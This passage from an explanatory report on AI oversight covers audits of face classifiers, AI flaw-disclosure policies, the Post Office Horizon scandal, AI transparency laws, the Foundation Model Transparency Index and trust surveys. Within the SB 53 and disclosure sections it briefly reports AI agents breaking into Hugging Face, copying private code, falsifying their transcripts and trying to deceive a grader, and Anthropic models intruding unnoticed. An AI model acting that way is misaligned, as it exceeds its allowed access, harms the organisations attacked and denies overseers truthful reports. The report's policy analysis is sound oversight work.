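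Gyges also thinks the comparison with banking fails because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. But Anthropic has given up some control. It could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, but under the newer terms it cannot block METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included embedded evaluators among Amodei's proposals for legislation. A law could require companies to admit them, though it would also have to define who counts as independent. The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September calls for outside assessments without defining this, Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry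 them out.

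## When does a discovered error get corrected?

An inspector who finds an error usually has to rely on the organisation that runs the system to fix it, and that organisation may have reasons to delay or refuse. Few researchers have measured what companies do after an outsider publishes a fault in their AI. The best before-and-after evidence comes from two audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

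### Face classifiers, before and after

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft and IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Two photograph collections that researchers commonly used for such tests were 80% and 86% light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments. They ran the portraits through each product in April and May 2017.

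The overall error rates, from 6.3% to 12.1%, hid large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* reported that none of the three products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but all of them misclassified at least a fifth of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the names removed. The New York Times reported the results in February 2018 with the names included.

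For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the original audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

| Company | Named in the original audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
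| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. The new versions improved most for darker-skinned women, the group for which the audit had found the most errors. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy elsewhere. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse once a rival had improved.

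This is good evidence that public naming helped, but not proof. Ruchir Puri of IBM said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. IBM must therefore have started around mid-2017, months before it received the results. The researchers also chose the companies for reasons such as market share, so the named and unnamed companies may have differed in other ways.

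Another weakness is that the 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are missing, so either company could have been improving just as fast from a higher error rate. This is unlikely for Amazon. The smallest improvement among the named companies was 17.7 points, and to match it Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 49% in 2017, roughly that of random guessing. Kairos would have needed a rate of about 40%, which is high but possible.

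### How far the repairs went

IBM tested its new model on a copy of the researchers' collection and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's repeat audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its model gave with more than 99% confidence. For a customer who used every answer, the product would have been much less accurate than IBM reported, and without the repeat audit, outsiders might not have known.

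Companies may also repair only what auditors publish. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products differed least between groups at classifying gender, a task on which auditors had publicly criticised both companies and after which both had released updates. This strengthens the case that publicly naming companies leads them to correct errors, since Amazon had now been named too, but it also suggests that the corrections are limited to the task criticised. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

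Even the improvement in classifying gender is hard to track. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns that companies may since have trained their products on the parliamentary portraits, which would make a good score on them weak evidence of accuracy on other faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) used new photographs and found that all five systems it tested, including Amazon's and Face++, were less accurate for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North.

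Several of the companies later withdrew from the market, at least partly. After the protests against racism in the United States in June 2020, IBM stopped selling face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender classifier, along with tools for estimating age and emotion, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Microsoft said that people could use such tools to stereotype others or unfairly deny them services. Lowering the error rate does not remove that danger, and nobody could have decided from an accuracy audit whether the product should exist.

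### How a report reaches a developer

A face classifier does one task, and anyone with labelled photographs can measure its mistakes. Someone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose chatbot may not know whom to tell, whether she broke the terms of service by looking, or whether the developer will agree that it is a flaw.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks outsiders face when they look for flaws in AI systems. Leading companies' terms prohibited them from testing for most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others chose less sensitive subjects or shared results only with friends. People who knew staff at a company seemed to get into its research programme more easily. These observations come from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their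 colleagues, so they don't show how common the problems are.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, so they suggest that companies let universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. An appeal leaves more control with the company, but it also helps people whom no university will vouch for.

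In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw usually tell nobody, email a single company or post about it on social media. He proposed a standard form with the details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw, and a system that sends the report to everyone who can help. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) may work on models from several companies, so telling only one of them leaves the others exposed. A report of poisoned training data may also need to reach whoever supplied the data and the firms that built products on the model.

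Makers of ordinary software often offer rewards and legal protections to outsiders who find security flaws. Google alone paid outside researchers $12 million for this in 2024, according to Longpre. He said there were no comparable rewards or protections for finding most other flaws in AI systems, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer bounties.

### What developers agree to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no such channel. The table shows how the policies treated some common types of flaw.

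| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions that hijack the model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies most readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content, which the policies often exclude.

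Companies have reasons for excluding some model behaviour from their bug bounties. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who typed it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta excludes behaviour that outsiders cannot consistently reproduce. A company can't patch a model's tendency to invent facts as it would patch a missing check in OpenSSL, and paying for every report of a false statement would be too expensive. Some excluded reports may still be read, since Google has a separate channel for some kinds of abuse. But where no other channel exists, no one has agreed to consider a report from a person harmed by a chatbot's false statement.

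Among policies that mention AI, 67% offer researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the rest, and 65% commit to a timetable for responding, compared with 31%. These differences may only reflect that companies with thorough policies are more likely to cover AI too. Companies are still revising their policies, and at least twenty changed what they say about AI in 2024.

A good policy does not guarantee a repair, and evidence about repairs is scarcer. Piao and colleagues report that another team told several companies that imperceptible changes to a text could disrupt their language software. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that the US government's testing centre found in ChatGPT Agent. But the centre had a working relationship with OpenAI and the flaws put customers at risk,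 and companies are most likely to act on reports of this kind.

Faults that a company's own staff notice can also go uncorrected. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The UK Post Office delayed for longer, leaving faults in its accounting system uncorrected for years while it prosecuted people based on the system's figures.

### Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with Horizon, a computer system that is not AI. The subpostmasters who ran local branches used it for their accounts. If a branch had less money than Horizon calculated, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13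 suicides*.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams was satisfied that Post Office staff, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. The Post Office still maintained that the system was accurate. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

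Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors in the Post Office's Horizon system, but an accused subpostmaster could see only their own branch's accounts. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office and obtained the log during the case. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

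The Post Office had much more to lose from a correction than the makers of the face classifiers did. IBM could fix its product and advertise the improvement. If the Post Office had admitted that Horizon could report shortfalls that did not exist, it would have cast doubt on every conviction that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office was also the supposed victim of the thefts and often the prosecutor, so it had a stake in the cases it was deciding whether to bring. Subpostmasters had to use Horizon, whereas a developer unhappy with IBM's classifier could switch to Microsoft's.

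### Seeing a fault and having the power to fix it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of technology, argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that it can be disconnected from power, so someone may see what is wrong but have no means of changing it.

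Horizon partly bears this out. The engineers who recorded the bugs did not decide whom to prosecute, and journalists could not stop the prosecutions. The magazine Computer Weekly published subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009, but the Post Office kept prosecuting for years. *Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Subpostmasters had such an audience a decade before they won in court, so an audience was not enough by itself.

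But seeing the evidence mattered a great deal once a court was willing to weigh it. The subpostmasters had complained for years that Horizon was wrong, and the records helped them prove it. Ananny and Crawford's argument is a good reason to go beyond disclosure, but disclosure remains just as important, because a court that can order a remedy still needs to know what went wrong.

*Gender Shades* is a harder case for the argument. Buolamwini and Gebru had no authority over Microsoft, IBM or Megvii and never saw inside their products, yet all three products improved. The researchers could rely on the companies' fear of losing customers and reputation. That pressure works best when the repair is cheap, customers can switch to a rival, and the company can admit the fault without facing large claims. Borrowers rejected by a bank can apply much less of it, because they cannot threaten to leave.

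### What correction depends on

A named person or team needs to be responsible for the repair and have the authority to change the system or stop it. Responsibility for Horizon was split between Fujitsu, which maintained the software, and the Post Office, which relied on it in court. Responsibility for AI products is often divided in a similar way. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in a model from one company, instructions written by another or documents the hospital supplied, and each organization can blame the others. Under Longpre's proposal, all of them would receive a report, but someone would still have to decide which one makes the repair.

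The owner should also be required to answer reports of errors. The Horizon inquiry's first recommendation was that the government and, where appropriate, the Post Office and Fujitsu should respond to its recommendations in writing by 10 October 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepted this and gave the government's reply. The answer can be a refusal. When Epic disputed the Michigan team's study of its sepsis model, readers could at least compare the arguments. A duty to answer every report in full would be harder to meet, as Daniel Stenberg's experience with large numbers of AI-written reports to curl shows. A developer might reasonably ask for enough detail to reproduce a flaw before the time limit for answering begins.

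If an organisation's answer is inadequate, an outside body must be able to impose consequences, as in Bovens's definition of accountability. The High Court could order the Post Office to disclose records and rule against it. A public inquiry has less power. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and disclosed about 2.3 million pages of documents to the parties, but it cannot convict anyone. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the final report would not appear before September 2026, and the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges. The article predicts that more victims will die before the report is published.

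People who have already suffered harm need a way to contest the decisions made about them, because repairing a system does not undo its past mistakes. Microsoft's new classifier did not help the people the old one had misclassified. When New York's laboratory replaced its DNA program, the old cases did not reopen automatically. Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions by a special law in 2024, after individual appeals had proved slow. By October 2025, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. In the loan-screening example, retraining the model on complete records would not reverse the bank's past refusals in Riverside. To correct those, the bank would have to keep the old applications, tell the borrowers about the error and reconsider their loans.

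Complaints can also reveal an error, provided someone counts them. Suppose a chain of 10,000 shops normally catches 20 managers stealing each year, and the number jumps to 80 after it installs new accounting software. Each accused manager knows only that her own figures look wrong, and her denial sounds the same as a guilty manager's. Head office can see all 80 cases and ought to suspect the software. Nigel Railton, chair of the Post Office, acknowledged in July 2025 that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

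## What do transparency laws require, and do companies comply?

Many of the inspections described so far took place because a company agreed to them, a judge ordered them or a researcher happened to have the data. Since 2023, lawmakers in New York City, the European Union and several American states have required companies to allow some kinds of access. Their rules differ in what a company must make available and who may see it.

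| Type of rule | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone can read a document the company has prepared | Training-data summaries under the EU's AI Act; safety frameworks under California's SB 53 |
| Report to a regulator | Officials receive documents or news of an incident | Technical documentation under the AI Act; incident reports under SB 53 |
| Researcher access | Researchers get data and analyse it themselves | The EU's Digital Services Act |
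| Independent audit | An auditor examines the company or its system | New York City's Local Law 144; Illinois's SB 315 |

Only researcher access and audits let someone other than the company examine the evidence.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to officials and business customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, notes that the Act requires little public transparency from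 model developers.

Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with these rules. A developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies. Of the 13 companies in the Index, seven had signed the whole code by late 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta and DeepSeek, had signed none of it. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation they prepare for regulators, but under the Act it can't require them to publish it.

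On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force a week earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as machinery will apply from August 2028.

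The bank in the loan-screening example would therefore have more than another year to prepare. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems appears to be a kind of audit. But the Act lets most providers of such systems assess their own compliance, so the bank might never have to let in an outside auditor who could find Hillside's missing defaults.

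### What California counts as an incident

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and they must tell state officials about any "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

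Broadly, the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

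A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The attack on Hugging Face did not meet this definition, according to Goyal and colleagues, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and copied its private code, but nobody was hurt. The attack comes closest to the fourth category, because some agents falsified their transcripts and many tried to deceive a grader. A lawyer could argue that a test of hacking skill is not a test designed to provoke deception, but would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer also decides first whether an event qualifies, and outsiders may never learn that the question came up.

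A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials many trivial reports, but it also means they will mostly hear about failures after serious harm, when a report is least useful for prevention. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that they can learn about failures before serious harm occurs.

### Researcher access and the fine against X

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to European society, such as election interference, can ask these companies for publicly visible data. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for non-public data, but a national regulator must approve the researchers and their project.

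In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three violations was restricting researchers' access to data. X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect even public data automatically, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two violations were misleading blue ticks and an inadequate public library of advertisements.

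The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, a long wait for anyone studying an election. Even after the fine, researchers had to sue in Berlin before a court ordered X to release data on Hungary's vote. A legal right to data is valuable, but researchers may need lawyers and time to use it. The right covers platforms, not AI models as such, and the AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to examine a chatbot.

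### Laws and promises about outside audits

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Some American states are now applying the idea to frontier AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes the measures, some of which the group helped shape.

| State | Measure | What it does |
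|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to bring interested parties together to set standards for auditing organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
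| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend a law |

Of these measures, only the one in Illinois requires developers to be audited. California and Virginia have started with the auditors, which may be sensible given how little agreement there is about what an AI audit should involve. New York City required audits first, but its rules left open how auditors should get access to an algorithm, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out.

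The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed Independent Verification Organizations, which would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that licensing would also create a market for auditors and let insurers price the risks of frontier AI. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification. The bill has supporters from both parties but had not become law by late 2026.

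The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. When it announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted:

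- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

So the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor who starts on time may at first have few standards to audit against. The accord also sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract.

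### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

It is too early to judge how well most of these rules work, but New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record. Since July 2023, employers using a tool the law covers have had to tell applicants about it and publish the results of its yearly bias audits.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a study that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had filed audits after 14 months and that the city had not taken action against anyone.

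The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may have no automated tool, may have put their audit somewhere hard to find or may be waiting for an auditor. Others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to their tool, which is easy to do under the city's definition. The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's judgement. Two companies could use the same software on identical applicants, and only the one that gives the score more weight than anything else would need an audit.

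The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, because only the employers knew how they used their tools. A job seeker who finds no notice likewise cannot tell whether software will score her application, so she has no grounds for a complaint. The city mostly relied on complaints to enforce the law.

Nearly all the audits that employers published reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold that American employment lawyers use as a rule of thumb. If a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, and an official might investigate further. Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio, but an employer with a poor result may still risk a fine rather than publish it, so the published audits could overrepresent good results. The software makers may also have already adjusted their tools to pass the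 0.8 test, in which case the tools really would have met it.

According to Columbia News Service, the law also led some employers to stop using automated tools, which lawmakers may not have wanted. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to measure and publish the bias of the people who replace the software.

### The state reviews the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls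 to the city's complaint line, which misdirected 75% of them.

These findings suggest that companies published little partly because the city enforced the law poorly. The city missed problems even at companies it examined, and people who tried to complain often could not reach the right department. The city has promised improvements, and the review may put pressure on employers. But handling complaints better will not help applicants who don't know that an employer used a tool.

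The city has a similar problem with its own AI. A separate state audit in 2026 found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

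### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

No comparable study has measured compliance with the new laws on frontier AI, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the leading developers tell the public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use and effects. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the size of its training data.

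The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six more from public information. Two researchers separately scored every indicator, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could challenge their scores, and these challenges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
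|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

The companies disclosed the most where it benefited them. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know to judge the results. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand such information because they take on some of the risk when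 they build on a model.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe or its statements true. The researchers check whether a disclosure answers the question, but they don't inspect the company. A company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Some of the Index's researchers also have ties to its subject. Rishi Bommasani, who leads it, helped write the EU's code of practice, and another joined Google after the team had settled the scores.

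### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers kept only nine of them unchanged for 2025. They modified, split or merged others to produce 36 more, and wrote 55 new ones. Some indicators became harder to meet. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by listing broad abilities such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

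Wan and colleagues do not say how much of the fall came from these changes, but the published scores allow a rough breakdown.

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 58 |
| The nine that were also in the 2025 edition, using their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine, using their 2025 scores | 49 |
| All 13 companies in the 2025 edition | 41 |

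Lower scores among the companies in both editions account for only about six points of the 17-point fall. Most of the rest comes from the four newcomers, which averaged 21.5. Harder questions could explain much of the six-point decline and may also have lowered the newcomers' scores. The overall fall is therefore weak evidence that the returning companies became much more secretive.

The evidence of a decline is stronger for what particular companies disclosed. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used. Meta also released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Harder questions cannot explain these changes, because each company had previously published the information.

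Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret because the company submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company's own report can include facts that outsiders would never find. Comparisons with 2023 have the same problem, because the researchers relied on public information for every company that year. In their 2024 reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's improvement.

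Companies have also become less willing to take part. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but there appears to be no 2026 edition yet. The next edition could show whether the EU's rule on training-data summaries has made a difference, since the researchers wrote their data questions to match the EU's template.

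### Why companies disclose so little when nobody checks

A company that cares only about money will comply with a disclosure rule if

p × F > C

where p is the chance that officials catch and penalise it for not complying, F is the fine, and C is the cost of complying. *Null Compliance* calculates that the largest fine under New York's hiring law is $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Suppose an audit costs $30,000. An employer facing the largest fine would then need to think it had at least a 5.5% chance of being caught. That may sound low, but the city found one problem where the state found at least 17, and it had reviewed only 32 companies.

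Publishing a bad result is more expensive. If an employer's tool favours men, the published audit could help rejected women sue. Suppose this adds $300,000 to the employer's expected costs. The employer would now comply only if it thought the chance of a penalty was above 60%. The employers with the worst tools therefore have the strongest reason not to publish their audits, which are the ones the public most needs to see. They may also avoid commissioning an audit, which *Null Compliance* calls deliberate ignorance.

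Larger fines would help only if officials could also find violations. Some of that work is becoming easier. For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. For five of the six, the agent missed less than the human team did, though experts had to discard irrelevant results. A city could use similar software to check thousands of employers' websites for audits, but it would still not know which employers used a hiring tool.

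New York could solve part of that problem by requiring every large employer to declare either that it uses no covered tool or where it has published its audit. An employer that declared nothing would then clearly be violating the law, and a former employee could expose a false declaration.

Protecting companies that publish their audits could also reduce C. *Null Compliance* notes that an employer that follows the city's law may give evidence to the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination, and no federal rule protects the employer. Such protection would encourage publication, but if it were too broad, victims of discrimination could not use the audits in court.

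### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of disclosure-first rules can argue that governments don't yet know enough to require much more. Auditors disagree about how to test a frontier model, and a law that prescribed testing methods today could soon be out of date. A disclosure rule costs less and is easier to revise. According to Stanford HAI, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed transparency measures as a common-sense part of AI regulation.

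Publication can also make later enforcement possible. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for ignoring its own safety framework or for making false statements about catastrophic risks. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so one of them could reveal that the company's published account is wrong. New York's job seekers have less protection, since they cannot sue an employer for failing to publish an audit.

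The Index also offers some support for voluntary disclosure. In 2024, companies revealed new information because academics asked for it and published the scores, even though the companies faced no fine for refusing. IBM later scored 95 points, so a company can do business in AI without secrecy. But participation collapsed in 2025, and the companies with the most widely used models mostly scored below 50. Publicity seems to have worked best on companies that already had a commercial reason to be open.

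Freedman and Hadfield object that the public cannot know what a company has chosen not to disclose. They write that the public learned of the July 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies involved decided to reveal them. This is slightly overstated for Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, though Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. In Anthropic's cases, neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models had broken into appear to have noticed at the time.

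The disagreement is partly about timing, since a government can require disclosure now and add audits once it has competent auditors. California is doing roughly this. Until audits begin, its officials will have the same difficulty as the students in New York. If a company reports no critical safety incidents, they cannot tell whether none occurred, the company missed one, or it decided that an incident did not meet the definition.

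## Does transparency make people trust AI more?

Supporters of transparency expect it to expose errors and raise public trust in AI. Trust here means a willingness to rely on a system or the people who run it, whether or not that reliance is justified. In surveys, people report little trust in AI and strong support for independent testing. In experiments, transparency has sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it, depending on what people learn and how they learn it.

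### How much people trust AI now

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults in late September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A large majority wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slowed development. The poll came about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so some of the distrust may be a response to what companies had disclosed.

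Gallup has asked more specific questions. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 2% of American adults fully trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions and another 29% trust it somewhat. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. (People could choose more than one.)

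Familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough to make people trust it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, and among adults under 30 the figure fell from 30% to 20%. However, people often misjudge how much they know, and overall trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

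In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 24.5% of Americans said that generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce their output, and 28.9% said the systems can operate in the public's best interest. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative view of AI firms, though they think much worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

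People also expect more openness from a machine than from a person. *The Human Black-Box* describes three experiments, each with about 200 people, that measured how much people thought a decision-maker should have to explain. One question was about a judge or an algorithm that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. People demanded between 0.34 and 0.93 points more transparency from the algorithm on a seven-point scale.

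### Wanting an audit and trusting the result

These surveys don't show that independent audits would make people trust AI. Gallup asked who should test AI systems, not whether the tests would change anyone's mind. Some of the 72% may want independent experts to do the testing because they expect the experts to find something wrong. Others may support audits but refuse to let an AI system assess their loan application, whatever the auditor concludes.

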